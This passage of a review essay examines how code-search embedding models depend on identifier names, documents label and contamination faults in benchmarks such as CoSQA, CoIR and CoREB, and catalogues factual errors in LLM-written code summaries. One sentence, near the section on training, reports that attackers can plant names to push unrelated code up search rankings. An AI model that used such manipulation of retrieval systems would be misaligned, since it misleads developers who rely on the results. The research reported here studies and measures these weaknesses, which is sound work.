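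*CLARC* concludes that the models rely on superficial wording and not on what the code means, which is too strong for the better models. Ranking 500 functions at random would give an average MRR of about 1.4, so even a score of 27.6 requires a good deal of information from something other than names. Voyage-code-3 still reaches 80.7 on standard-library functions with random names. Renaming leaves keywords, constants, operators and structure in place, and these can be very informative. For example, the benchmark's `IsDigit` function checks whether a character is a digit by comparing it with '0' and '9', and that comparison is still visible after the function is renamed.

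The benchmark also includes versions compiled to assembly or WebAssembly, two low-level languages. Compiling removes the names completely. For standard-library functions in assembly, Voyage-code-3 has an MRR of 29.0 and OpenAI's model has 8.6. These scores are weaker evidence about the effect of names than the results with random strings, because compiling changes much else. The assembly is about six times as long as the source, and the models have probably seen few English descriptions of it.

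### Shared words or shared meaning?

Renaming deletes words that functions share with queries, but the embedding models must be using what names mean and not just matching those words. The keyword formula BM25, which only matches words, has an MRR of 8.2 on the first group and 14.6 on the second, even with every name in place. The embedding models score far higher on the same queries.

The query for `IsDigit` weakens this argument a little because it contains the word "digit". An embedding model breaks names into pieces, so it can link the query to `IsDigit`, while a keyword formula that treats the name as a single word misses the link. The embedding model may therefore be matching parts of words in some cases where it appears to match meaning.

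Some of the drop for functions with project-defined types comes from losing exact matches between the query and the code. The instructions for these queries asked for input and output types, and one published query mentions a structure called `OptAnc`. Renaming replaces `OptAnc` in the code but leaves it in the query. The standard-library functions are a cleaner test, because many of their types are built into the language, like `char`, and keep their names. On these functions, random names lowered Voyage-code-3's score by 6 points and OpenAI's model's by 19. These drops are probably better estimates of how much the models depend on the meaning of names than the larger drops for functions with project-defined types.

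### Missing names and misleading names

A model can reasonably use names, because programmers choose them to tell readers what the code is for. People rely on them too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that descriptive names help programmers find bugs faster, and that misleading clues in code give them false first impressions.

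Sometimes a name is the only evidence of what code does. In the third group in *CLARC*, the functions that call helpers, neutral names lower Voyage-code-3's MRR from 80.5 to 31.4 when the search index stores each helper as a separate item. The drop is only from 85.4 to 58.6 when the helpers' code is in the same item as the function that calls them. In the separate version, a line that used to call a helper with an informative name now calls `func_b`, and the code that would explain `func_b` is elsewhere, so a careful human reader would struggle too. Low scores after names are removed therefore show that a model depends on names, but not that names mislead it.

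For that, the names have to be false while the code still contains the answer. Shen and colleagues took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet and renamed them in three ways: with similar names, with placeholders, and with names borrowed from a randomly chosen other function. They changed only names defined inside the function, including its own, so its behaviour stayed the same. These are the MRRs for search:

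| Encoder | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |

Placeholders lowered the encoders' scores by 14 to 20 points, and borrowed names lowered them by a further 25 to 36. Missing information cannot explain the second drop, because a placeholder contains no more information about the function than a borrowed name does. The encoders are following the false names. In the 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, shuffled names did hardly any more harm than random strings. They had retrained their model on the shuffled code, so it could learn that names were uninformative. Most names in ordinary training code are accurate, so models trained on it learn to use them.

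MRR doesn't show which function ranked first, so Shen and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using language models instead of encoders. Each model saw a function with two descriptions, the correct one and that of the function whose names had been borrowed. GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description 99% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, but only 76% of the time with borrowed names. Llama 3 70B fell from 99% to 73%. Both models could evidently work out what the code did without its names, yet they often chose the description that matched the borrowed ones.

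This matters for rerankers, whose task is similar, though the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and current ones may be harder to mislead. Names also have less influence when a few nearby lines are enough to determine the answer. When Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a single variable and the surrounding code made it clear, a misleading name changed accuracy by less than 3 points and sometimes increased it. Search requires judging the purpose of a whole function, so names have more room to mislead. They can also mislead a model that is writing a summary.

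No real code base has borrowed names on every function, so these results can't be read as an error rate. Uneven naming is much more common. In *SACL*, Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025) removed the docstrings and replaced the names of functions and variables throughout a collection of Python code. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small then ranked the correct function 26th on average. When they restored the names and docstrings of everything except the correct function, its average rank fell to 97th, although its own text hadn't changed. Irrelevant functions now ranked above it because they were better named and documented, even though their documentation described something else.

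An old function with terse names in an otherwise tidy project would be at a similar disadvantage, though probably a smaller one, because few real functions have no informative names at all, and a handful of very bad cases can make an average rank much worse. When the correct function lost its docstring and function name but kept its variable names, restoring the other code only moved its average rank from 1.7 to 2.0. A reranker does not remove the problem. When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the most relevant function from the first 50 results plus the correct one, both models did much worse once the names were gone.

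Attackers can also exploit code search's dependence on names. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, found that planted names can push unrelated code up the ranking for a chosen query, including in commercial search models. The risk is mainly to teams that index code from outside their own organisation.

### Can training reduce the dependence?

Encoders can learn more about what code computes than these search results suggest. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid the comparison operator in an `if` statement and had CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT predict it. They then swapped the two branches, which changed the right answer from `==` to `!=`. The models got both versions right in most cases. Renaming the variables lowered GraphCodeBERT's performance by only about 1–4%.

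This task is much easier than search because the clues are close to the gap, the function names were unchanged, and the model doesn't have to compress the function into a single vector. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem is how developers train search encoders. If names are enough to match most docstrings to their functions, the model gains little from attending to anything else.

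The obvious remedy is to train on code without helpful names, and the *CLARC* researchers tried it. They trained two of the models further on 5,472 new pairs from 99 other projects, using either the original names, neutral placeholders or random strings. These are the MRRs on functions with project-defined types:

| Names in the extra training | CodeT5+: names kept | CodeT5+: random | OASIS: names kept | OASIS: random |
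|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.7 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 60.2 |
| Original | 67.0 | 23.8 | 78.3 | 45.6 |
| Neutral | 60.6 | 24.1 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| Random | 60.0 | 32.0 | 68.2 | 45.4 |

The gap remains in every row. CodeT5+, the weaker model, improved on everything. Training with random names narrowed its gap from 35 points to 28, but it scored 7 points lower on normally named code than it did after training with the original names. The same training narrowed the gap from 29 points to 15 on standard-library functions but widened it on functions with helpers.

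OASIS got worse on both kinds of code in this group, whichever names the researchers used in training. The gap between its two scores shrank after training with random names only because its score on normal code fell further. Training on ordinary code also hurt it, so the extra training itself probably caused the decline, perhaps because the dataset was small for a model that was already good. This makes the OASIS results weak evidence about whether training on renamed code could work.

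This kind of training, which shows the model a query and a renamed function, also never identifies the original and renamed versions as the same program. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) supplied that information in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*. They made several versions of each function by renaming variables, swapping the branches of `if` statements and converting one kind of loop into another. They then continued training four encoders with a contrastive loss that counts all versions of a function as matches.

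Each encoder was given one program as the query and had to find others that solve the same problem. On Java programs, CodeBERT's ranking score fell from 77.3 to 51.2 when all the rewrites were applied to the test set. The new training raised its score on the rewritten programs to 59.3. Across all the encoders and datasets, the training recovered a median of 29.6% of the drop.

So most of the loss remained, even though the test used the same kinds of rewriting as the training. It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to plain-language search, where names are often the most direct link between an English query and the code. This training probably wouldn't help much with near-clones either, because learning to treat a renamed function as the same program doesn't teach a model that reversing a comparison sign changes what the program does.

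*Deep Code Search with Naming-Agnostic Contrastive Multi-View Learning* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much better resistance to renaming in plain-language search. Its system, NACS, adds together two matching scores. CodeBERT computes one from the function's text, and the other comes from the function's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, with the variable names removed. When Feng and colleagues replaced the variable names in CoSQA with others from the same dataset, the MRR of NACS fell only from 70.8 to 70.4, while seven other models lost between 8% and 38% of theirs. For the query "timestamp remove timezone", GraphCodeBERT dropped the labelled function from 2nd place to 28th.

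This test was milder than the ones above because function names did not change, and neither did the docstrings in the published examples. NACS's strong result is also hard to explain. The reported weight on the syntax-tree score is 0.0001, so nearly all of the total should come from CodeBERT, whose MRR on its own fell from 65.2 to 55.8. Unless the syntax-tree score is on a far larger scale than CodeBERT's, it could do little more than break ties. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

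Better training labels may help somewhat. Before its extra training, OASIS had the smallest losses of the three open models in *CLARC*. *OASIS* (2025) describes training the model on graded labels for how well each piece of code fits a description, instead of the usual right-or-wrong labels. Graded labels reward the model for detecting smaller differences between functions. However, OASIS still lost 28 points on functions with project-defined types, and Voyage-code-3 lost less, so better labels are at best a partial solution.

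Gupta and colleagues left the encoder unchanged but gave it generated descriptions as well as code. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short description of each function that the first search returns. The system then ranks the functions by a weighted average of two similarities, one between the query and the code and one between the query and the description. On the HumanEval programming problems, with all names and docstrings removed, this raised the share of queries with the correct function in first place from 18.9% to 31.7%. With the names intact and only the docstrings removed, the share stayed at 98.8%. Unlike training on random names, the method did not reduce accuracy on well-named code in this test, but it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to renaming. It also makes the ranking depend on a generated summary, which can repeat a misleading name.

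## What do high scores on code-search benchmarks measure?

When Li and colleagues ran ten search models on CoIR, the commercial model Voyage-Code-002 scored 81.8 on the CodeSearchNet part and 29.8 on the CoSQA part (nDCG@10 multiplied by 100). Both parts use functions from the same GitHub collection, but in CodeSearchNet the model has to find the docstring for a given function, while in CoSQA it has to find the function that answers a web query. Faults in the two datasets probably account for much of the gap, though the model may also be better at the first task.

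Researchers have documented four faults in code-search benchmarks: some labels are wrong, some queries are unlike anything a programmer would type, some test data also appears in training data, and a lot of correct code has no label. These faults can make a score too high or too low.

### Wrong labels

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that around 51% of the queries in CoSQA are paired with code that doesn't match them. Others have since cited the figure, including Xue and colleagues, who describe it as a result of functional verification. But the first version of *CoSQA+*, from June 2024, doesn't explain how the estimate was made or mention running any code to produce it.

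The dataset contains non-matching pairs by design, and the 51% may include them. For each query, Huang and colleagues took the function that a CodeBERT-based search model ranked as most similar, and asked people to mark the pair 1 if the code answered the query and 0 if it didn't.

The two teams also apply different standards. For a query about measuring the distance between two points, Huang and colleagues accept a function that returns the squared distance. Gong and colleagues accept only code that does everything the query asks.

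A benchmark that reuses CoSQA's data can lose the distinction between pairs marked 1 (the code answers the query) and pairs marked 0 (it doesn't). CoIR lists about 19,000 training queries and 500 test queries from CoSQA, which is close to the full 20,604, and Xue and colleagues report that every query in CoIR has exactly one right answer. Unless CoSQA's annotators rejected very few pairs, CoIR probably treats some of the pairs they marked 0 as right answers, at least in the training data.

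Better evidence about the test data comes from Xue and colleagues, who inspected 80 of the 500 test pairs by hand. They judged 37.5% clearly wrong, 22.5% weak and 40% reasonable. The sample is small, so the true share of clear errors could be anywhere from about 27% to 48%, and the reviewers were building a rival benchmark, which may have biased their judgments. Still, their examples are hard to dispute. The labelled answer to "python check file is readonly" tests whether the user has permission to read the file. The labelled answer to "how to make seconds to time in python" is `time2seconds`, a function that does the reverse.

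That last pair shows how a wrong label can give the worse system a higher score. A system that ranks `time2seconds` first gets a reciprocal rank and an nDCG of 1, even though that function does the opposite of what the user wanted. A system that ranks a correct converter first and `time2seconds` second scores 0.5 and 0.63 on the same metrics.

Across a whole test set, though, wrong labels probably lower the scores of good systems. If 37.5% of the labels were wrong, a system that always put correct code first and never returned the mislabelled functions would score 62.5 out of 100. If 51% were wrong, it would score 49. None of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored above 32.8 on CoSQA, which looks less poor if even such a system would score only 49 or 62.5.

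### Correct code without a label

Suppose a programmer searches for "remove duplicates from a list but keep the order". The first three results are all correct implementations, but the benchmark has a label only for the third. The scores for this query are

$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.33,\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}10=\frac{1/\log_2 4}{1/\log_2 2}=0.5$$

The programmer has working code at rank 1 and can stop there. With labels on all three functions, both scores would be 1.

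It isn't safe to assume that a function in a code-search benchmark answers only its own query. In a later version of *CoSQA+*, Gong and colleagues judged 20 candidate functions for each query. Of the functions that answered at least one query, 36.7% answered two or more. They also surveyed 200 people, most with programming experience, who estimated on average that several code examples would meet their needs in 63% of searches. Li and colleagues list having only one right answer per query among CoIR's limitations.

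CoIR's version of CoSQA also appears to contain each function about three times on average, since its search pool has about 21,000 items but CoSQA has only 6,267 distinct functions. Identical copies get identical vectors, so a model can't distinguish the labelled copy from the others. With three copies in random order, even a perfect model would average (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/3, or 0.71.

Adding human labels helps, but people can judge only the code that a search system has already found. For the 99 web queries in CodeSearchNet, Husain and colleagues used their own baseline models and a keyword engine to pick ten candidates per query and language. They reported a separate score for only the labelled functions, because a new tool might find relevant functions that nobody had labelled.

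The first version of *CoSQA+* used three older encoders to select five candidate functions for each query. One of them, CodeBERT, scored an MRR of 0.392 on the benchmark, almost the same as OpenAI's much newer text-embedding-3-large, which scored 0.393. CodeBERT's additional training on code search may explain this, but CodeBERT had also helped select the functions that could count as correct.

### Queries that nobody typed

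CodeSearchNet's main test uses docstrings as queries. Husain and colleagues warned in the original paper that the same person often writes the docstring and the code at the same time, using the same vocabulary in both. A model that depends heavily on names therefore has an advantage on this test, and it would lose part of that advantage on queries from people who didn't write the code.

One benchmark's own results show that the choice of queries can change which system looks best. On the docstring test, a model with self-attention (the mechanism behind Transformers) had an average MRR of 0.70, against 0.62 for a much simpler model that ignores word order. On the 99 web queries, the simpler model came first, and an ordinary keyword engine was competitive with all the neural models. These were small models from 2019, so the same reversal may not happen with current ones.

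Other parts of CoIR are further from search. In one, Li and colleagues cut each CodeSearchNet function in two at a random point and ask the model to find the second half given the first, which they present as a test for code completion. Xue and colleagues object that it mostly measures how well a model continues a string of text, and that both halves have the function's name as a title.

In another part, the query is a whole conversation with an AI assistant. Most models scored poorly here even though the earlier turns often contain a complete solution. One reason is that the models read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a very long query. When Li and colleagues let a model called GTE read 4,096 tokens, its score rose from 28.5 to 51.3. The same change lowered another model's score from 33.5 to 27.5.

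### Test data that models have already seen

CodeSearchNet has been public since 2019, and developers have used it to train many of the models they later test on it. Xue and colleagues calculate that CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of the CoIR benchmark's code and text by volume. Their effect on CoIR's average score is smaller than that share suggests, because the average gives ten datasets equal weight and only three of them draw on CodeSearchNet.

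Li and colleagues looked for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of a dataset instead of a general skill. They subtracted each model's CoIR average from its CodeSearchNet score. The difference is 29 points for OpenAI's Ada-002 and 26 for Voyage-Code-002, but about −1 for E5-Mistral, a large general model, and −3 for BM25, which involves no training. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would some models being good at matching code with docstrings, including docstrings absent from their training data.

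Estimates of direct overlap between training and test data are no more certain. Xue and colleagues cite a finding that 15–25% of test items in "CodeSearchNet-style" data have near-duplicates in the training data. Husain and colleagues removed near-duplicates from CodeSearchNet itself, so the finding may apply to other collections or be based on a looser definition of a duplicate.

Xue and colleagues also ran an experiment on memorisation. They took programming-contest problems and had a language model change the names, the setting and the wording while keeping the underlying task. Two models then tried to solve both versions. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt:

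| Model | Contest dates | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sept 2024 – Jan 2025 | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan – Apr 2025 | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2024 – Jan 2025 | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan – Apr 2025 | 28.5% | 30.3% |

The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some of the originals. Claude's results fit this fairly well, since it did worse only on the older problems. Gemini's results are harder to explain, because it also did worse on problems published after its stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Either its training data runs later than that, or the rewriting made some problems harder to follow. The experiment gives a good reason to avoid old problems in a benchmark, but because it tests models that write code, it doesn't show how much an embedding model's search score depends on memorisation.

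### A benchmark labelled by running code

Xue and colleagues designed CoREB, released in May 2026, to avoid all four faults. It starts from 342 rewritten problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection that its maintainers keep updating with new contest problems. The search pool is the mix of 3,414 correct and failed programs described earlier. The 1,065 that pass every test can count as right answers, and the 2,349 failed ones serve as distractors. Of the text-to-code queries, 68% have several right answers.

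There are three tasks. In text-to-code, the query is a problem statement, a summary of one, or a short search phrase. In code-to-text, the query is a program, and the pool contains the original problem statements plus four misleading variations on each. In code-to-code, the model has to find the equivalent of a program in another language. These are the nDCG@10 scores on the newer of the two releases, which has 175 problems and 1,744 programs:

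| Model | Text-to-code (all) | Problem summaries only | Short queries only | Code-to-text | Code-to-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.434 | 0.573 | 0.000 | 0.813 | 0.698 |
| C2LLM-7B | 0.443 | 0.582 | 0.004 | 0.795 | 0.659 |
| C2LLM-0.5B | 0.430 | 0.566 | 0.003 | 0.753 | 0.656 |
| Jina-code-1.5B | 0.414 | 0.539 | 0.006 | 0.763 | 0.671 |
| Jina-code-0.5B | 0.386 | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.755 | 0.677 |
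| F2LLM-4B | 0.407 | 0.529 | 0.007 | 0.763 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.390 | 0.510 | 0.015 | 0.728 | 0.392 |
| F2LLM-1.7B | 0.383 | 0.481 | 0.008 | 0.715 | 0.383 |
| F2LLM-0.6B | 0.344 | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.665 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.328 | 0.477 | 0.005 | 0.660 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.349 | 0.452 | 0.008 | 0.617 | 0.384 |

No model scores highest on all three tasks, and size is a poor guide to quality. C2LLM-0.5B, a small model built for code, outperforms the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B on every task, although it has a sixteenth of the parameters. Scores differ most on the code-to-code task, where the best is more than double the worst.

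Comparing scores across tasks is riskier. Xue and colleagues call text-to-code the hardest task, with an average score of 0.39 against 0.52 for code-to-code. But 261 of its 1,117 queries are the short queries on which every model scores close to zero. Without them, the text-to-code average is 0.51, and the two tasks look about equally hard.

Of the 1,200 queries in Code-to-text, 190 have no right answer in the pool and score zero whatever the model does, so the highest possible score is 0.842. Gemini Embedding 2 achieved 97% of that maximum. Its recall@10 is also 0.842, so it found every available answer within the first ten results.

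Labels produced by running code can also be wrong. Xue and colleagues publish one record in which a C++ program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails its only test. The program's method looks sound, but as printed it lacks the `#include` lines it needs, so it may have failed for that reason alone. If many other programs failed for similar reasons, some of the distractors are nearly correct code, and the benchmark penalises models too heavily for ranking them high. The programming problems all come from contests, which are a narrow sample of what programmers search for.

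### Why do short queries score almost zero?

The short queries in this release average 13 tokens, compared with 117 for the problem summaries. Xue and colleagues consider the short queries the closest to real developer search and conclude that they give embedding models too little context. Larger models did no better, and reranking didn't close the gap.

Some of these queries may well be too vague to identify one problem. Xue and colleagues had a language model write them, and one type names only an algorithm or a data structure. Dozens of programs in the pool could reasonably answer such a query, but only those written for one problem count as correct. A near-zero score would then be another case of missing labels, and no search system could do much better.

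However, vagueness alone should not push the scores this low. Ranking all 1,744 programs at random would give an nDCG@10 of about 0.003, and eight of the eleven models score between 0.003 and 0.008. Suppose a query were so vague that it fitted ten of the 175 problems equally well. A model that found the programs for those ten problems and ranked them at random would still score about 0.05, more than three times the best result in the table.

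The one short query that Xue and colleagues print also describes a single, unusual problem. The task is to find the Kth character of a string after 10^100 rounds of inverting the string's case and appending the result to the string.

Short queries alone do not make models fail either. The web queries in CoSQA average 6.6 words, and Li and colleagues found that models score up to 32.8 on them, despite the wrong labels and a pool twelve times as large. CoSQA is easier in one respect, because its function names often resemble the query, while names in contest programs rarely do. But the models in CoREB can evidently connect English with contest programs, since C2LLM-7B finds about 98% of the right answers in its first ten results on the longer text queries.

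The models score at the level of chance on short queries but do very well with a summary of the same problem. This suggests a fault in the data, such as labels attached to the wrong problems, though nothing published confirms it. Reading what the models rank first for a few dozen short queries would be an easy check. Until somebody does that, the near-zero scores are poor evidence about how embedding search handles the queries that programmers type.

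### The case for large, cheap benchmarks

Careful labelling takes a lot of expert time. Gong and colleagues report that an expert who writes and runs tests needs 34 minutes to judge one pair of query and code. At that rate, one person would need about 234,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work, to judge the 412,080 pairs in the later version of *CoSQA+*. Husain and colleagues used docstrings because it was impractical for experts to label enough code to train a large model.

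Noisy data can also be good training data. Gong and colleagues further trained three encoders on either CoSQA or *CoSQA+* and tested them on 95 of CodeSearchNet's human-checked queries. The noisier CoSQA raised the MRR of CodeT5+ from 0.794 to 0.938, and the cleaner *CoSQA+* raised it only slightly more, to 0.953. UniXcoder showed the same pattern. CodeBERT, which had already been trained for code search, got slightly worse with CoSQA and slightly better with *CoSQA+*. Clean labels seem to matter most for a model that is already good.

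CoIR also covers a broad range of tasks and languages, and a developer can run a new model on all of them with a short script. It measures differences between models that text benchmarks miss. For example, GTE-Base ranks second of seven general models on BEIR, a standard set of text-search tests, but sixth on CoIR.

Automation is making better labels easier to produce. For the later version of *CoSQA+*, Gong and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes a test program for each query-code pair, runs it, repairs it if it crashes, and decides whether the code answers the query. On 1,000 pairs, the system matched 93.9% of the labels given by experts who had written their own tests. People who judged the same pairs without tests matched 89.1% of the experts' labels.

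Without the repair step, agreement fell to 85.4%, below the 88.3% for a language model that only read the code. The method is less accurate in other languages, at 80% for Java, 82% for Go and 85% for PHP.

Larger benchmarks can also detect smaller differences between models. CoIR's CodeSearchNet part has 53,000 test queries, enough to separate two models that differ by a fraction of a point, while CoIR's smallest part has 180. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If every query is a docstring, adding more docstrings gives a more precise measure of how well a model matches docstrings, but doesn't improve the estimate of how it would handle a programmer's own query.

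## What do generated code summaries get wrong?

The commonest errors in generated code summaries are descriptions of things the code doesn't do and additions that nothing in the code supports. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, took 100 Python and Java functions from popular projects and had Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4 describe each one. Three reviewers then read the 300 summaries and marked the factual errors:

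| Kind of error | Share of errors | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 35% | The summary misdescribes what the code, or a function it calls, does |
| Unsupported context | 33% | The summary adds a purpose, use or feature that nobody can confirm from the code |
| Type | 15% | The summary gives the wrong type for a variable or return value, such as text for a number |
| Name | 14% | The summary gets a name wrong or confuses two things with the same name |
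| Other | 3% | Minor faults, such as repetition |

These figures are shares of errors. They could be the same whether the reviewers found 30 errors or 3,000, so they don't measure how many of the summaries were sound.

The unsupported-context category probably overstates how much the models invent, because it also includes material that is irrelevant or too general but may be true. Every function in the sample depends on code elsewhere in its project, so mistakes about that other code are probably more common here than in summaries of self-contained functions. An automatic score based on the four categories agrees with human ratings better than overlap metrics do.

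Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, give examples from Java. According to one generated comment, a method throws an exception if a certain parameter isn't positive. The code actually returns `NaN` ("not a number"), so a programmer who relied on the comment would expect an exception that never comes. Another comment refers readers to a method called `addOption`, which the relevant classes don't have. A third describes an object as containing start and end positions in the source code, but the object's class has no such fields. The model was given only the method that returns the object.

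### How often are summaries wrong?

Kang and colleagues had three models write comments for 180 public Java methods. They compared each of the 540 comments with the code, the methods it calls and the comment a developer had written. False statements appeared in at least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, about a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. All three models are now old, and the methods were probably harder to summarise than average, because the researchers picked those with the longest human comments, from files in which developers had fixed bugs.

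Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, found a similar rate. Seven open models from the Granite, Llama 3, CodeLlama and Mistral families explained Java methods from GitHub. For each variable, class or other code element in a summary, eight Java experts judged whether the sentences about it were correct. The resulting dataset, CodeSumEval, contains 411 summaries with 9,933 element descriptions. Only 303 descriptions (3.1%) are wrong, but 130 summaries (31.6%) contain at least one.

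The two percentages differ so much because each summary contains about 24 descriptions. If each description had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 52% of the summaries (1 − 0.97²⁴) would contain an error. The real share is lower because errors cluster. A faulty summary has 2.3 wrong descriptions on average, partly because one false sentence can mention several variables.

The prompt may have caused some of these errors. It included a request for the "business purpose" of each method, which a model can often only guess from a single method out of context.

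Checking a summary took the experts 30 minutes or more, so an automatic check would be useful. Maharaj and colleagues built a detector that first lists the code elements in the method and in the summary. An element that appears only in the summary counts as invented. For the others, a language model judges whether the summary describes each one correctly, and a single wrong description is enough to reject the summary.

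With GPT-4o as the judge, the detector reached an F1 of 0.73, averaged over faulty and sound summaries. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o the code and the summary and asked it to list the errors, it scored 0.28. Accepting every summary would score about 0.41, so GPT-4o must have rejected many sound summaries. The detector still makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised. For example, it can miss a code element when the summary has "prepared statement" instead of `PreparedStatement`, and it tends to reject true details that go beyond the code.

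### Where the plausible details come from

Maharaj and colleagues used a Java method called `getJobID`, which takes the name of a job and does nothing except return −1. Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database, trying to retrieve the job's ID and storing the job's status in a variable. Most methods called `getJobID` probably do something like this, so a reader who hadn't opened the code would have no reason to doubt the description.

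The borrowed-name experiments by Shen and colleagues support this. They found that a misleading name shifts a summary towards what the name suggests, rather than just making it worse at random.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute 52.1% of the errors in CodeSumEval to complex code, such as nested conditions or several function calls in one expression, and 13.2% to names. Most of the rest come from missing knowledge about a library or the language. For instance, Llama 3 70B described a Java method called `int16` as using a data type of that name, which exists in C# and Go but not in Java. In a few cases the model relied on an outdated comment.

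These percentages are less reliable than the error counts, because the annotators had to infer the cause of each error. The causes also overlap. For example, an error about a function whose code isn't in the model's input could count as either missing knowledge or reliance on names.

A wrong summary can also lead a model to give a method the wrong name. *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (2026) tests models that summarise a method before naming it. The researchers examined cases in which summarising first didn't clearly help, and in 64 of them the summary had misdescribed the method. Even small factual errors led to inaccurate or incomplete names. If a team adopted one of these names, the next model to summarise the method would be given a misleading name.

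### Intended and actual behaviour

In several of these examples, the model described what the code seems meant to do rather than what it does. These are the same when the code is correct, so an accurate summary of correct code doesn't show which one the model described. To tell them apart, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, had a model explain a program, broke the program with a small mutation, and had the model explain the new version in a fresh session. The model passed if a person could identify the mutation by comparing the two explanations.

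This method comes from a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element in first place:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]    # edited version: return self.heap[-1]
```

The edited version returns the last element, so for the heap `[1, 4, 2]` it returns 2 instead of 1. GPT-4 summarised both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap", which matches the method's name and presumably what the programmer wanted.

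A string in the code can mislead a model just as a name can. One of the test programs printed a list of customers with their wallet balances. An edit made it print the contents of their shopping carts instead but left the label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 still described the output as a list of wallet balances.

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had written and the researchers had then revised. They made 27 edits to each program. Some removed, repeated or moved a statement, others changed a constant or parameter, and others changed an operator such as `<`. Two researchers judged all 324 pairs of explanations separately and agreed on 96.6% of them. The table gives the share of edits that showed up in GPT-4's explanations:

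| Kind of program | Edits reflected |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading | 17.3% |

Multithreaded programs are hard for people to follow too, because several parts run at the same time and can change the same data. Whether the edit was near the beginning, middle or end of the program made no measurable difference.

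More complex programs are also longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of length. The median program was 60 lines long when GPT-4's explanation reflected the edit and 116 lines when it missed it. An explanation of a longer program has to skip more of the code unless it grows at the same rate. Some of the fall from 76.5% to 17.3% is therefore probably due to explanations that left out the edited line, so the table doesn't show that 83% of summaries of multithreaded code are false.

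The second experiment used 50 human-written programs from a collection of programming problems, with three edits to each. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of these edits, compared with an average of 38.9% in the first experiment. Khatib and colleagues attribute the improvement to most of the human-written programs being single functions. But GPT-4 did much worse than its 76.5% for single functions in the first experiment, which is the fairer comparison. It may be better at describing code it wrote itself, or the human-written problems may be harder.

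### False, or only too general?

Khatib and colleagues count a summary as a failure if it is false or if it is too general to mention the edited line. A merge sort, for example, begins by checking whether the list has more than one element. When the researchers reversed the comparison sign, the function returned every non-empty list unsorted, but GPT-4 still described a check for a length greater than 1. A summary that is too general, by contrast, may be true of both versions of the code. The researchers don't report separate counts for the two kinds of failure, so the share of false summaries could be well below the share of missed edits.

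The boundary between inaccurate and imprecise explanations is not always clear. In one program, the function `find` follows a chain of links to the root of a set and returns it. The researchers changed `return i` to a bare `return`, so that the function always returns nothing. Neither of GPT-4's explanations mentions the return value, and the researchers treat both as accurate but imprecise. That seems too generous for the second, which still describes the function as finding the root, so a programmer who read it would expect to get the root back.

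Leaving out detail is often the right choice, and professional documentation writers insist on it. In *Precision in Practice*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four documentation experts who work on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, review summaries generated by GPT-4.5 and a research system called PRIME. The experts rejected 57.4% of the summaries, mostly for reasons other than inaccuracy, such as non-standard terms or needless detail. The official description of a function called `onReceiveEvent` is one short sentence about when the function runs and what developers can do with it. The experts objected to a GPT-4.5 summary that also explained how the function extracts and checks the event's data. A summary detailed enough to reflect every mutation would often fail their review.

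Some of the faults that the researchers treat as documentation style are factual errors, though. `StartupVisibility` is a list of the visibility states an app can have after it starts. GPT-4.5 described it as an action that sets the visibility, which the researchers classify as a failure to indicate the right category of function. A developer who believed the summary would expect `StartupVisibility` to change the app's visibility.

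The same team built a system that looks up the project's own terms before it writes a summary. Experts accepted 86% of its 580 summaries for a later version of HarmonyOS. 11 summaries (1.9%) got the function's category or behaviour wrong, and 27 (4.7%) left out critical information or didn't fully cover the limits on the function's use. These error rates are far lower than those in the Java studies, but the summaries are also much shorter. The published examples are a sentence or two long, so each contains far fewer statements that could be false.

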